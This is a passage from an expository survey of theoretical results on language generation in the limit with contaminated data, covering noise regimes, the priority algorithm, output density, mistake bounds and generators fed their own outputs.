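If one example may be false, the adversary can show a single cell from each of 1,000 columns. If the generator's next output is in one of those columns, the adversary leaves that column out of the target, which makes one of the examples false. If the output is in any other column, the adversary leaves that column out instead. As with the primes, no deadline works for the whole collection.

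In the grid, unlike the primes, some targets do not even have a deadline of their own. Li and Zhang divide the columns into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider what the generator outputs if the adversary starts with one cell from each column of a block. Suppose that for infinitely many blocks, the output is in the same block. The target then consists of all those blocks, minus the column that the generator picked in each. The adversary can start with one cell from each original column of any of these blocks. Only the cell from the removed column is false, and the generator's next output is a mistake because it is in that column. The blocks keep getting longer, so this mistake can come after arbitrarily many examples, and the target has no deadline. If the output is in the same block only finitely often, Li and Zhang choose the blocks differently and again get a target without a deadline.

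This problem arises only when the target has infinitely many columns. If the target has ten columns and there is at most one false example, any 12 distinct examples include at least 11 valid ones, so two of those must share a column. Any column with two examples must be valid, since at most one of them is false. If the target has infinitely many columns, the adversary can keep choosing examples from new columns. Even then, a generator that always outputs from the column with the most examples will eventually succeed despite any finite number of false examples.

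Li and Zhang use the noisy closure dimension to prove that tolerating one false example is equivalent to tolerating any finite number. For uniform generation, the equivalence follows from their result that if a collection's dimension is finite at noise level 1, it is finite at every level. For non-uniform generation, they take a generator that tolerates one false example and group the languages by their deadlines. One group contains the languages with a deadline of at most 10 examples, the next contains those with a deadline of at most 11, and so on. The languages in each group share a deadline for one false example, so the group's dimension is finite at level 1 and therefore at every level. A new generator can then work through larger groups and higher noise levels as it sees more examples, which gives every target a deadline for every finite number of false examples.

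This leads to an exact condition for non-uniform generation with false examples. Such generation is possible if and only if the collection is the union of an expanding sequence of collections, C₀ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ ⋯, each of which meets the condition for uniform generation, a finite dimension at level 1. Raman and Raman had found a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for the non-uniform case, and they conjectured that the exact condition would have to go beyond both. Li and Zhang showed that the two conditions are equivalent.

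Bai and colleagues' hierarchy does not collapse this way because its generators rely on different evidence. A generator that only has to succeed in the limit can wait for particular strings, such as the numbers from 0 to 250, because the adversary must eventually show them. If the generator must succeed by a deadline that cannot depend on the order of the examples, the adversary can withhold those strings until the deadline has passed. The generator must then rely on whatever valid strings it receives, and more of them can compensate for more false examples.

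### Deadlines that ignore the noise level

In these results, the deadline may grow with the number of false examples. Bai and colleagues show that a deadline that does not depend on this number can be met exactly when generation is possible without any examples.

Suppose a generator's deadline for some target is 100 examples, however many of them are false. Since every example could be false, the generator must produce valid outputs after receiving any 100 or more strings, such as the integers from 0 to 99. Now suppose it has such a deadline for every language in the collection. If it were fed 0, 1, 2 and so on, its outputs would be valid for each language from some point on, even though it had received no information about the target.

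Conversely, if a fixed sequence of strings eventually stays inside every language, a generator can output that sequence and skip any string the adversary has already shown. False examples can't mislead this generator because it uses the examples only to decide which strings to skip.

A collection of just two languages can fail this test. Raman and Raman use the even numbers and the odd numbers. While the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on, the generator will output infinitely many odd numbers or infinitely many even ones. Suppose it outputs infinitely many odd numbers. The adversary chooses the even numbers as the target, waits for an odd output after the proposed deadline, and shows only even numbers from then on. Counting only the valid examples towards the deadline does not help, because half of the numbers up to any even number are valid.

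Bai and colleagues found that, for a countable collection, a generator can succeed without examples exactly when every finite group of languages shares infinitely many strings. The primes collection meets this condition because any finite group of its languages lacks only finitely many families. The generator can list the primes in order, skipping those that have already appeared. If the target lacks the family of the 50th prime, every output from step 51 onward is valid. In this collection, a single false example rules out any common deadline, but a generator that ignores the data makes at most one mistake.

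### Generators that must name a language

A proper generator has to name a whole language from the collection, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every language it names is contained in the target. *Language Generation with Replay* notes that this stricter requirement can be met for every countable collection when the data is clean, although the generator must be able to check whether one language is a subset of another as well as whether a language contains a given string.

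Mehrotra and colleagues show that one false example can make every proper generator fail, even on a collection of just two languages. L₁ contains every positive integer except 1, and L₂ contains every positive integer except 2. The adversary lists all the positive integers, so the false example is 1 if the target is L₁ and 2 if it is L₂. Because the list is the same in both cases, the generator cannot use it to identify the target. It must answer L₁ or L₂, and neither language contains the other, so either answer may be wrong. A generator that outputs single strings can still succeed, because every integer above 2 belongs to both languages.

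This failure is partly a matter of definition. Once 1 and 2 have both appeared, every unseen string in L₁ is also in L₂, so a generator that picked the wrong language and drew new strings from it would still produce valid output. The mistake would matter if the system could repeat its training data, or if the adversary omitted a string instead of inserting one. In Mehrotra and colleagues' version with an omission, the adversary shows only 3, 4, 5 and so on. A generator that picks L₁ when the target is L₂ may then output 2, which is new but invalid.

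Most of Mehrotra and colleagues' own generators for contaminated data avoid the problem because they are not proper, meaning they can output a language outside the original collection. They output either the intersection of several languages or a language with finitely many changes.

### Whether these collections matter in practice

Li and Zhang prove that at least one collection has a gap between clean data and data with one false example. They write that this gap suggests noise fundamentally affects what language models can generate, but that claim is broader than their theorem. Nobody has shown that English or working computer code resembles a grid of infinite columns.

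In the example with upward and downward languages, every generator that is a computer program fails on some computable target after a single false 0. The adversary can run the generator to decide what to show next, so its own strategy is also a program. The resulting target is computable because its positive members appear in increasing order. This weakens the objection that the most damaging examples need uncountable collections, whereas a countable list can include every language that some program could print. The result is consistent with the theorem for countable collections because that theorem's generators can look up whether any language on the list contains any given string, which no program could do for a list of all the computable targets.

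The examples also show how very little evidence can decide between two incompatible kinds of output, which could plausibly happen in real data. If only one document shows which of two conventions is correct, one false document can imitate it. Developers who scrape text from the web are closer to the generator that has no limit on the number of false examples than to the one that knows there are at most 250.

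However, besides inserting one false string, the adversary in these proofs arranges all the valid examples in response to the generator's outputs. In the example with upward and downward languages, it has to keep doing so forever. Accidental errors don't come with such an arrangement. Repetition also makes no difference in the game, while in real data a true statement may appear thousands of times and a stray error only once.

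In these proofs, a generator also fails completely if it keeps making mistakes forever, even rarely. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, count mistakes instead, which can give a very different result even with clean data. In one of their examples, an uncountable collection of languages, the strings come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each language lacks at most one string from each block. No generator can guarantee that it will eventually stop making mistakes. But a generator that works through the blocks in order, never repeating an output, makes at most one mistake per block. Even if the adversary uses up strings as fast as the generator does, the generator makes no more than 2,000 mistakes in its first million outputs.

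The other example is a countable collection, which the positive theorems cover. Each of its languages contains all but finitely many strings. For any finite number of steps, the target may be a language that lacks everything the generator outputs in those steps, so a generator that is certain to succeed eventually can be wrong every time for arbitrarily many steps first.

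## Proofs about false examples that keep arriving

The proofs so far assume that the adversary supplies only a finite number of false examples, so the errors must stop altogether at some point. Mehrotra and colleagues call this a particularly strong assumption in a game with an unlimited supply of data. A source that gets one document in a thousand wrong produces 1,000 false examples in its first million documents and a million in its first billion. A filter that cuts the error rate to one in a million slows the false examples but doesn't stop them.

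Mehrotra and colleagues therefore limit how often false examples appear instead of how many there are. The noise rate of a language after n examples is the fraction of those examples that lie outside it. They distinguish three regimes by the noise rate of the target:

- Finite noise: the adversary inserts only finitely many false examples, as in Raman and Raman's model.
- Vanishing noise: the false examples may go on forever, but the noise rate tends to zero.
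- Constant noise: the noise rate may start high, but from some step onward it never exceeds a fixed limit c, such as 10%.

Suppose the target is the set of positive integers that are not perfect squares, and the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. The false examples are the squares, which keep arriving forever but make up only about √n of the first n examples, so the noise rate approaches zero. It is 1% over the first 10,000 examples (100 squares), 0.1% over the first million (1,000 squares) and 0.0001% over the first trillion (a million squares).

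The rate counts distinct strings, so repeats don't affect it. It also describes a trend, which no finite dataset can establish. For example, a stream with vanishing noise may begin with a million false examples in a row.

*Program Synthesis in the Presence of Infinite Number of Inaccuracies* (Jain, 1994) had already applied such limits to Gold's problem of naming the target, for finite, vanishing and constant noise. As with finite noise, a learner may be unable to name the target even when it can easily generate valid examples. If the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on, the target could be all the positive integers or only the non-squares, but non-squares are valid outputs in both cases.

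### Why the earlier methods fail

Raman and Raman's second-half rule relies on the later half of the data eventually being clean. In the case with squares, the later half of the first million examples contains 293 false ones, from 708² to 1,000². The later half of the first 100 million contains 2,929. Keeping only the latest tenth or hundredth of the examples would not help, because any fixed share of a long enough stream still contains squares.

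The expansion trick fails when there are infinitely many false examples. It adds only languages that differ from one of the originals by finitely many strings, but the target combined with the false examples differs from the target by infinitely many. Also adding every language that differs by infinitely many strings would make the collection uncountable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would no longer apply.

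Even a countable selection that happened to include the right altered language would not be enough. With finite noise, all the false strings eventually appear in the data, and the generator can't output them after that, but with infinite noise there are always false strings that haven't appeared yet. In the example, the altered language is the set of all positive integers, and a generator that had learned to produce its members could output a new square at every step.

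### The priority algorithm

Mehrotra and colleagues proved that, for every countable collection, a generator can still succeed in the limit if the noise rate falls to zero. This holds even if the adversary also omits infinitely many valid strings and the generator does not know how quickly the noise rate falls.

Their algorithm checks every language's noise rate, but it never discards a language that fails. The target may fail too, if many false examples come early. Failing instead moves a language back in the order in which the generator takes intersections. At step n, the algorithm works as follows:

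1. Each of the first n languages has its own limit on the noise rate. The limit is 1/4 for L₁, 1/8 for L₂, 1/16 for L₃ and so on, so all the limits together add up to 1/2. A language passes if its noise rate is within its limit.
2. Each language gets a score, which is its position in the list plus the step at which its current unbroken run of passes began. If it fails at step n, the algorithm uses n + 1 as the start of the run.
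3. The generator sorts the languages by score, lowest first, and settles ties by position in the list.
4. It intersects them in that order, stops just before the intersection would become finite, and outputs an unseen string from the result.

Suppose L₁ is the set of squares, L₂ is the set of non-squares and L₃ is the set of all positive integers. The target is L₂, and the adversary lists the positive integers in order, starting from 1.

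L₁ passes at the first step and fails at every later one, because at least half of the examples are then non-squares. Its score is therefore n + 2 from step 2 onward. L₃ contains every example, so its score stays at 4. The target fails for the last time at step 55, when 7 of the 55 examples (12.7%) are squares, and its score stays at 58 after that. Through step 56, L₁ ranks ahead of the target, so the generator wrongly outputs squares at every step. At step 57 the score of L₁ reaches 59 and the order becomes L₃, L₂, L₁. The intersection of L₃ and L₂ is the set of non-squares, and intersecting that set with L₁ would leave nothing. The generator therefore outputs only non-squares from then on, after 56 mistakes.

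The general proof works the same way. The target fails only finitely often because its noise rate tends to zero, so its score eventually stops rising. If a language fails infinitely often, its score grows without limit, and it eventually ranks below the target permanently. Only languages that also stop failing can stay ranked above the target, and only finitely many do, because a language's score is always higher than its position in the list.

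Some of the languages that stay ahead may be wrong, as L₃ is in the example. They do no harm as long as they and the target have infinitely many strings in common, which the limits on the noise rates guarantee. Once these languages and the target have all stopped failing, the share of examples missing from at least one of them is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which equals one half. At least half of the examples seen so far therefore belong to all of them, and since that number grows without limit, the intersection is infinite. The generator therefore always gets as far as the target, and every output is valid.

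### Why omissions cost so little

In the original game, the adversary had to show every valid string, which eventually ruled out any language missing one of them. Under the priority algorithm, a language drops in the ranking only if too many examples lie outside it, so the algorithm does not rely on any particular string.

In the earlier example with the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3, the adversary can now show nothing but multiples of 6 forever, apart from an occasional false example. The multiples of 2 then always stay ahead of the target, but the generator's outputs are still valid because they are multiples of 6. Omitting strings can keep a wrong language under consideration and limit the generator to a smaller part of the target, but it can't make the generator produce strings outside the target.

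Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the game's rules, which penalise the generator for producing an invalid string but not for failing to produce a valid one. They also show that infinite noise does far more damage if the generator must cover a substantial share of the target. Bai and colleagues' result on infinitely many omissions covered only streams without false examples, and the expansion trick extended it to streams with finitely many. The new theorem allows infinitely many omissions and infinitely many false examples, although it doesn't cover uncountable collections such as Bai and colleagues' upward and downward languages.

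Omissions have no natural rate comparable to the noise rate. A valid string missing after a million examples may still appear later, so nobody can tell at any step how many strings the adversary has omitted.

### How long success takes

The theorem guarantees only eventual success, which can take an extremely large number of examples. With √n false examples among the first n, a target at position 10 has a limit of 1/2,048 and doesn't pass permanently until about 4.2 million examples have arrived. At position 50, the lower limit raises this to about 5 × 10³⁰ examples.

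Other limits can work much better. The proof only requires that they add up to less than 1. The generator could therefore use 1/(4i²) for the language at position i, for a total of about 0.41. The limit at position 50 is then 1/10,000, and the target passes permanently after 100 million examples. But no choice of limits gives a deadline that holds for every stream, because the adversary can begin with any number of false examples.

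Mehrotra and colleagues also show that the generator can handle vanishing noise without the scores. It can intersect the languages that pass at the current step, taking them in their original order. If a group of languages has only 1,000 strings in common, its members cannot all pass after more than 2,000 examples, because at least half of the examples, which is more than 1,000 strings, would then belong to every one of them. So once there are enough examples, the passing languages up to and including the target must share infinitely many strings. Both versions have to determine whether an intersection is infinite, and it is not known whether simpler queries would be enough.

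Kleinberg and colleagues adapt their weighted vote to false examples by reducing the weight of a language that lacks an example, instead of removing the language. For a finite collection of q languages, one version makes at most 2(M + log₂ q) mistakes by the time the adversary has inserted M false examples. With 1,000 languages and 1,000 false examples in the first million, that is at most 2,019 mistakes, or about 0.2% of the outputs. The bound rises with each false example, so it does not show that the mistakes ever stop. The priority algorithm does eventually stop making mistakes, but its guarantee does not limit how many it makes before then. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open whether better algorithms could bound the total under vanishing noise.

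### When the noise rate does not vanish

If the noise rate may stay just above one half, an adversary can defeat every generator with only two languages, the even numbers and the odd numbers. As in Raman and Raman's example with these languages, the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. The generator outputs infinitely many numbers of one kind, and the adversary makes the other kind the target. With a limit of 51%, the adversary never has to stop counting, because from step 50 onward the noise rate stays within the limit whichever kind is the target.

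A limit of exactly one half rules out this strategy. After 51 examples, the even and odd numbers cannot both have a noise rate of at most 50%, because each language would need to contain at least 26 of the examples. The same is true at every odd-numbered step. From some point on, the target must meet the limit at all these steps, so the other language must exceed it at all of them, and the generator can choose whichever language meets it.

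This case also shows why the generator needs scores. Suppose L₁ is the odd numbers, L₂ is the even numbers, and the adversary shows 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. L₂ passes at every step, while L₁ fails at odd-numbered steps and passes at even-numbered ones, when its noise rate is exactly 50%. Without scores, the generator would return to L₁ at every even-numbered step because L₁ comes first in the list, and it would make infinitely many mistakes if the target is L₂. With scores, each failure pushes L₁ further back, and the generator outputs only even numbers from step 3 onward.

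The margin is very small. If both languages also contain 0 and the adversary shows 0 before counting from 1, both noise rates are at most 50% at every step. The languages share only 0, which the adversary has already shown, so every generator fails.

Generation can fail at much lower noise rates when the collection contains more languages. One of Mehrotra and colleagues' examples amounts to ten languages, each consisting of the positive integers that do not end in a particular digit. If the adversary counts upward from 1, about 10% of the examples are false whichever language is the target. At least one final digit must appear infinitely often in the generator's outputs, so the adversary makes the language that excludes that digit the target, and the generator never stops making errors. With 1,000 languages, one for each possible three-digit ending, a noise rate of about 0.1% is enough to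 cause failure.

For any constant noise rate above zero, then, there is a finite collection on which every generator fails. Mehrotra and colleagues can therefore present a vanishing noise rate as the exact condition for a guarantee that covers every countable collection. If the noise rate is 0.1% after a million examples, success is still possible on every countable collection as long as the rate keeps falling towards zero, but a rate that stays at 0.1% can make success impossible on some collections.

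### Which collections survive a constant rate

Many collections can survive a constant rate, and Mehrotra and colleagues describe exactly which ones. Generation fails at a limit c if the collection contains a finite group of languages with two properties:

- The languages have only finitely many strings in common.
- A single stream could have any of them as its target, because every one of their noise rates eventually stays at or below c.

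If there is no such group, generation is possible, even with arbitrary omissions.

The argument for failure generalises the one about even and odd numbers. The adversary can show all the shared strings first, since they are valid in every language in the group. Every new output then lies outside at least one of the languages. Because the group is finite, outputs must lie outside some particular language infinitely often, and the adversary makes that language the target.

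When no such group exists, the priority algorithm works with one change: every language gets the same limit, c. The target eventually stops failing, and so do the finitely many languages that remain ahead of it. Any of these languages could then be the target of the same stream, so they must have infinitely many strings in common. This version of the algorithm uses the value of c, unlike the version for vanishing noise.

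The condition can be hard to check because it refers to every possible stream, but any collection of k languages is safe if c is below 1/k. With three languages and a limit of 30%, at most 90% of the examples can be missing from one or more of the languages. At least 10% therefore belong to all three, so the languages must share infinitely many strings. The examples with 0 and with last digits show that this guarantee doesn't extend to c = 1/k, though in the digit example the adversary needs nine extra strings that all ten languages contain.

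For these collections, the generator doesn't need to be given the noise rate. It can use Raman and Raman's noisy closure and raise the noise level as more examples arrive. If no group of the three languages shares a finite, non-zero number of strings, 1,000 examples are enough for a noise level of 333. If the noise rate stays below some fixed number less than one third from some point on, the noise level will eventually exceed the actual number of false examples, and the outputs will be valid.

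Infinite collections can also be safe. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's collection of arithmetic progressions, any finite group in which every two progressions overlap has infinitely many numbers in common. A dangerous group must therefore contain two progressions that don't overlap, such as the even and odd numbers. Two such progressions can't both stay within a limit of 50%, so the whole collection tolerates a noise rate of up to and including 50%.

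The collection built from primes tolerates even more noise. A single false example rules out a common deadline for its languages, but any finite group of them shares infinitely many strings, so generation in the limit is possible at any constant noise rate below 100%. The size of a collection and its sensitivity to a single false example are therefore poor guides to the noise rate it can withstand, which depends on whether incompatible languages can explain the same data.

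When they can, it may be unclear what the generator should be aiming for. If half of the examples are even numbers and half are odd, nothing in the data makes one language the target and the other the noise. Li and colleagues avoid the problem with a model that has no target and no limit on noise. For every language in the collection, they compare the number of outputs outside it with the number of examples outside it. A generator that alternates between even and odd numbers does well by this measure, because half of its outputs and half of the examples lie outside each language. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) also drops the assumption that the data fit a language in the collection, but it draws the examples from a probability distribution. It notes that several natural definitions of success lead to pathological results.

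## Proofs about varied output and about tolerating some errors

So far, success has meant producing valid strings that the generator hasn't received. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a generator that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on meets this standard for English. Much less contamination is enough to make a generator fail if it must also cover a fair share of the target language. Allowing occasional errors, however, lets a generator succeed at noise rates that would otherwise make success impossible.

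### Measuring variety

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, measure variety by density, which they introduced in an earlier paper. They put all strings in a fixed order, such as from easy to hard or from important to unimportant. The output density is the share of the target's first n strings that the generator produces before the adversary shows them, as n grows. If the generator outputs 4, 8, 12 and so on, its output density is 1/4 when the target is the positive integers and 1/2 when the target is the even numbers.

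This share may keep fluctuating, so density has two versions. Roughly, the lower density is the level that the share eventually stays above, and the upper density is the highest level to which it keeps returning. For example, the integers from 2! to 3!, from 4! to 5!, from 6! to 7! and so on have an upper density of 1 and a lower density of 0, because each block, and each gap between blocks, is far larger than everything before it.

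No deterministic generator can guarantee an output density above 1/2, even if it knows the target. The adversary can keep showing the first target string that neither side has used, which leaves the generator about half of the target's strings. Kleinberg and Wei first proved that a generator can achieve a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable collection, and later raised this bound to 1/2, which is optimal.

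Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, give a shorter proof, which also has a computer-checked version. Their generator keeps one language as its current guess and always outputs the first unused string in it. It incurs a loss when the adversary shows a string outside the guess, which means the guess was too narrow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator considers another language at every step, so such losses can add up to almost the whole target. Cai and colleagues' generator considers more languages only after its guess has survived for a long time, and the time required doubles at each stage. As a result, the losses among the first n strings grow only logarithmically in n.

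The limit of 1/2 depends partly on what the generator and the adversary are allowed to do. Cai and colleagues show that a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary fixes the order of its examples in advance. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that a generator can cover the whole target if some fixed share of its outputs, however small, may repeat earlier strings. Both results are for data without false examples.

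### Density with finitely many false examples

Mehrotra and colleagues prove that any output density achievable for all countable collections with clean data is also achievable with finitely many false examples and omissions. They use the expansion trick, which works here because adding or removing finitely many strings doesn't change a density. They state guarantees of 1/2 for upper density and 1/8 for lower density, which match the best clean-data results in Kleinberg and Wei's first paper. With the later improvement, the same theorem gives 1/2 for both.

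This is possible, for example, with a collection of two languages, the positive integers and the primes. The generator can answer each prime with the smallest unused prime and every other number with the smallest unused non-prime. If the target is the primes, the adversary can insert only finitely many non-primes, so the generator makes finitely many errors and covers half of the primes. If the target is the positive integers, the generator covers half of the non-primes, which make up almost all of the integers.

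Set density is the share of the target that the generator could produce if it stopped learning at a given step and kept generating. Mehrotra and colleagues compare output density to what a user sees over time from a changing model, and set density to the range of outputs a single model can produce. A developer who trains a model and then releases it would presumably care more about set density.

Despite finite contamination, a generator can achieve an upper set density of 1 for every countable collection, but the lower set density can fall to zero even when the collection contains only the positive integers and the primes. The adversary begins by listing primes. Since the target may be the primes, the generator must eventually output only sets of primes. The adversary then shows the number 1 and returns to listing primes. Because 1 may be a false example, the generator must eventually restrict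 itself to primes again. The adversary repeats this with 4, then 6, and so on, until every positive integer has appeared. The target can therefore be the positive integers, yet the generator has infinitely often output a set of primes, which has density zero in the positive integers.

The generator can achieve the upper density by switching to the set of all positive integers for one step whenever a new non-prime appears. If the target is the primes, it switches only finitely often. If the target is all positive integers, it switches infinitely often and has full coverage each time, but only for that step.

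With clean data, the first non-prime would have shown which language was the true one. Kleinberg and Wei had shown that even with clean data, a positive lower set density is impossible for some collections, but this happens only when the collection has infinitely many languages. Mehrotra and colleagues show that with an unknown finite number of false examples, it can be impossible with just two languages, and is whenever one is a subset of the other with a lower density of zero.

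### What a vanishing noise rate destroys

If false examples can continue forever, even at a rate that tends to zero, output density is no longer guaranteed either. Suppose the adversary shows the non-primes in order at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the primes in order at all other steps. The target could be the positive integers, with every example valid, or the primes, with 1,000 false examples in the first million and a noise rate that tends to zero.

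A generator that must eventually stop making errors has to allow for both possibilities, so from some step onward it can output only primes. Primes make up 7.8% of the first million integers and 5.1% of the first billion, and their density among all the integers is zero. If the target is the positive integers, the generator's output density and set density are therefore both zero, in both the upper and lower versions. The generator loses its variety even though the data are perfect, because it must allow for errors that the adversary could have made but didn't.

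The loss is smaller if the narrower language is denser. If the multiples of 10 replace the primes, the same kind of stream limits the generator to 10% of the positive integers. Mehrotra and colleagues show that for any positive density, there is a countable collection for which a vanishing noise rate prevents a generator from achieving that density. The priority algorithm can still produce valid output for all these collections.

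This failure depends on the order used to measure density. If the integers were listed with primes and non-primes alternating, the primes would have a density of 1/2. Cai and colleagues prove that a generator with clean data can achieve the optimal density for any finite number of orders at once, but choosing a different order doesn't protect every collection from noise.

### An adversary that can't show hard strings too early

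Mehrotra and colleagues recover density by restricting the order in which the adversary shows examples. They call an adversary M-bounded if, from some step onward, any valid example it shows at step n is among the first Mn strings of the target. If the target's strings are listed from easiest to hardest and M is 10, then once the bound applies, the adversary can't show the millionth string before step 100,000.

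The stream of primes breaks this rule if the target is the positive integers. It reaches the 10,000th prime, 104,729, at step 10,100, but a 10-bounded adversary could not present that number before step 10,473. Later primes appear even further ahead of the earliest step allowed, and the stream eventually breaks the rule for any value of M.

An adversary that obeys the rule can't make the integers look like the primes. If its first million examples come from the first ten million integers, at least 335,421 of them must be non-primes, because that range contains only 664,579 primes. After a billion examples from the first ten billion integers, at least 54% must be non-primes, and this share tends to 100%. The noise rate for the primes therefore can't tend to zero, so the generator can tell the two targets apart.

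More generally, n distinct valid examples from the target's first Mn strings make up 1/M of those strings, so a language that contains nearly all of the examples must contain nearly that share of the target. Mehrotra and colleagues adapt the priority algorithm to use this fact. Their version also moves a language back in the order if an example comes too early for that language, and it stops taking intersections before the result becomes too sparse.

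With a vanishing noise rate and any number of omissions, as long as infinitely many valid strings remain, the algorithm guarantees these lower densities for every countable collection:

- a set density as close as desired to 1/M
- an output density as close as desired to 1/(2M), because the adversary may use up half of the available strings

For M = 10, these are just under 10% and just under 5%. Neither density can be guaranteed to exceed 1/M, even in the upper version. For M = 10, this is because an adversary can list the multiples of 10 in order, with the other integers at steps 1, 4, 9 and so on, without showing any integer too early. The best output density for a bounded adversary is between 1/(2M) and 1/M, but its exact value is still unknown.

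Mehrotra and colleagues relate this result to curriculum learning, which means training a model on easier examples before harder ones. They suggest that this order may be crucial to learning from contaminated web data. The theorem supports part of the analogy, since an order can hide most of a language if it presents hard strings early, but not if it delays them.

However, the proof only requires the examples to cover a fair share of the early part of some list. Any list works, whether or not it is ordered by difficulty, as long as density is measured along it. The adversary may also omit most of the easy strings, which would make a poor curriculum. The theorem also doesn't address whether an easy-to-hard order helps developers adjust a model's parameters, which is the purpose of a curriculum in practice. Random sampling can break the rule, because a source with many rare strings will sometimes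 produce one from far down the list. Even within the game, naming the target remains largely impossible under the restriction, and a constant noise rate can still prevent generation.

### Allowing errors at a vanishing rate

The other way to recover variety is to let the generator keep making occasional errors. In the stream with non-primes at steps 1, 4, 9 and so on, the generator can again output a prime after each prime and a non-prime after each non-prime. If the target is the positive integers, it covers half of them. If the target is the primes, it makes one error for every false example. These errors never stop, but they make up 0.1% of the first million outputs and their rate tends to zero.

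Mehrotra and colleagues leave open what this relaxation would achieve for contaminated data in general. Strauss and colleagues answer a related question about omissions. Kleinberg and Wei had shown that if the adversary reveals only a part of the target with lower density α, the best output density that a generator can guarantee is α/2 if it must eventually stop making errors. For a revealed part with lower density 1%, the guarantee is therefore 0.5%. Strauss and colleagues raise it to 99% by allowing errors at a vanishing rate.

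For example, suppose the adversary shows only the multiples of 100, and the target is either those multiples or all the positive integers. The generator can output multiples of 100 most of the time and use the perfect-square steps (1, 4, 9 and so on) to work through the other integers. If the target is all the positive integers, the generator eventually produces every number the adversary withheld, but it reaches the millionth only at step one trillion. Density counts a string equally however late it appears, so a high density doesn't mean that the output will be varied over any realistic period.

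### Limiting the number of errors

With a constant noise rate, a generator may never be able to stop making errors, but it can still keep the number of errors close to the number of false examples. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for finite collections with their weighted vote, which makes at most 2(F + log₂ q) mistakes for q languages and F false examples. This is the γ = 1/2 case of a more general bound, (1 + 2γ)F + (log₂ q)/γ, where γ is a setting of at most 3/4. A lower γ reduces the number of mistakes the bound allows per false example but increases the fixed number it allows for learning which languages to trust.

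As with clean data, every language starts with a weight of 1 and the generator follows the greatest combined weight, but the updates differ. When the next example arrives, the generator multiplies a language's weight by 1 + γ if the language contains the example but not the output, and by 1 − γ if it contains the output but not the example. Otherwise the weight stays the same.

The generator could have output the adversary's new example, so the languages containing that example can't have had more combined weight than those containing the actual output. The total weight therefore never rises above q. A mistake raises the target's weight unless the next example is false, and only a false example can lower that weight. Mistakes therefore can't greatly outnumber false examples, because the target's weight alone would then exceed q.

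For the ten languages that each exclude one final digit, a noise rate of about 10% was enough to keep every generator making errors forever, and it leads to an error rate of about 10%. After a million examples, F is 100,000, and with γ at about 0.004 the bound is 101,630 mistakes. No generator can do much better, because at least one final digit must appear in 100,000 or more of its million outputs, and the target may be the language that excludes that digit.

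Kleinberg and colleagues also give a bound for infinite lists, whose fixed term depends on the target's position i. With γ at 1/2, the generator makes at most 2F + 5 log₂ i mistakes. If the target is at position 50 and √n of the first n examples are false, the generator makes at most 2,028 mistakes in its first million outputs. It is an open question whether a generator can meet this bound and also eventually stop making errors, as the priority algorithm does.

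A low error rate can also be misleading if the generator is allowed to repeat itself. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, point out that it can keep outputting the same valid string until the adversary shows that string. A generator that output one valid string 990,000 times and 10,000 different invalid strings would have an error rate of 1%, but almost all of its distinct outputs would be wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also analyse generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves. They study clean data, where allowing endless errors makes it possible to generate from more collections only if those collections are uncountable. With a constant noise rate, allowing endless errors makes a difference even for the ten languages above.

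These bounds also allow the generator unlimited computation. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a random lookup table to construct a countable collection for which a generator with unlimited computation makes no mistakes on clean data. Any generator limited to a reasonable number of lookups per output makes exponentially many mistakes on some targets in the collection.

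### Generation without a true target

The weighted vote's bound for finite collections holds for every language at once, even if the data don't come from any of them. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li and colleagues use this in their model, which has no target. They define the generator's regret for a language as the number of outputs outside that language minus the number of examples outside it, and they aim to keep the highest regret for any language small compared with the number of steps.

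Keeping the regret low is hard because the generator must produce new strings that fit each language about as well as the data do. If it could repeat the adversary's examples, it could keep the regret at 1 or below just by repeating the latest one.

For q languages and T steps, a generator can keep its regret below √(8T log₂ q). With 1,000 languages and a million steps, that is at most 8,928, or 0.9% of the outputs. Li and colleagues show that when contaminated data do have a target, the number of mistakes is at most the regret plus the number of false examples. If 10,000 of the million examples are false, the generator makes at most 18,928 mistakes, even with no information about the noise. Knowing the number of false examples in advance would allow a better choice of γ, which would lower the limit to about 10,900.

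This guarantee doesn't extend to all infinite collections, even very easy ones. Li and colleagues construct a countable collection for which a generator makes at most two mistakes on clean data, because any two valid examples are enough to identify infinitely many safe outputs. If the data may be contaminated, an adversary can force a regret of at least a third of the number of steps. Good performance on clean data therefore doesn't guarantee that errors will stay in proportion to the noise.

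Li and colleagues also identify a large class of infinite collections for which the regret stays small. Suppose a learner predicts whether each string in a sequence belongs to an unknown language in the collection, and is told the answer after each prediction. If an adversary can force at most a fixed number of wrong predictions, a generator can make its regret grow more slowly than the number of steps.

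*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* studies generators that learn from examples supplied by a random source. An output is valid if it is new and the source could have produced it. Without further assumptions, for any generator there is a source on which it fails almost every time at infinitely many sample sizes. But if the collection of candidate languages is finite and the source can produce every string of at least one of them, a generator's probability of error can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows.

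The source may also produce infinitely many strings that belong to no candidate language, but these count as valid output too. For example, if the source sometimes produces misspelled words, a generator that produces new misspellings of the same kind makes no error by this definition.

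## Proofs about generators that are fed their own outputs

In the games described so far, a false example could be any string outside the target. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal allow a false example only if the generator has produced it. They intended this as a minimal model of text written by a language model returning as training data.

At each step, the adversary shows either a string from the target language or one the generator output earlier. It can replay an output any number of times and doesn't reveal which examples are replays. Suppose the target is the even numbers and the generator has output 7 and 12. The adversary can show 7, but it can't show 9 unless the generator outputs 9 first.

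A returning output may also be valid, like 12. The generator therefore learns nothing from an example that matches one of its earlier outputs, because the example may be genuine or an old mistake. But an example that matches no earlier output must be valid. This includes the first example, because there are no outputs to replay yet.

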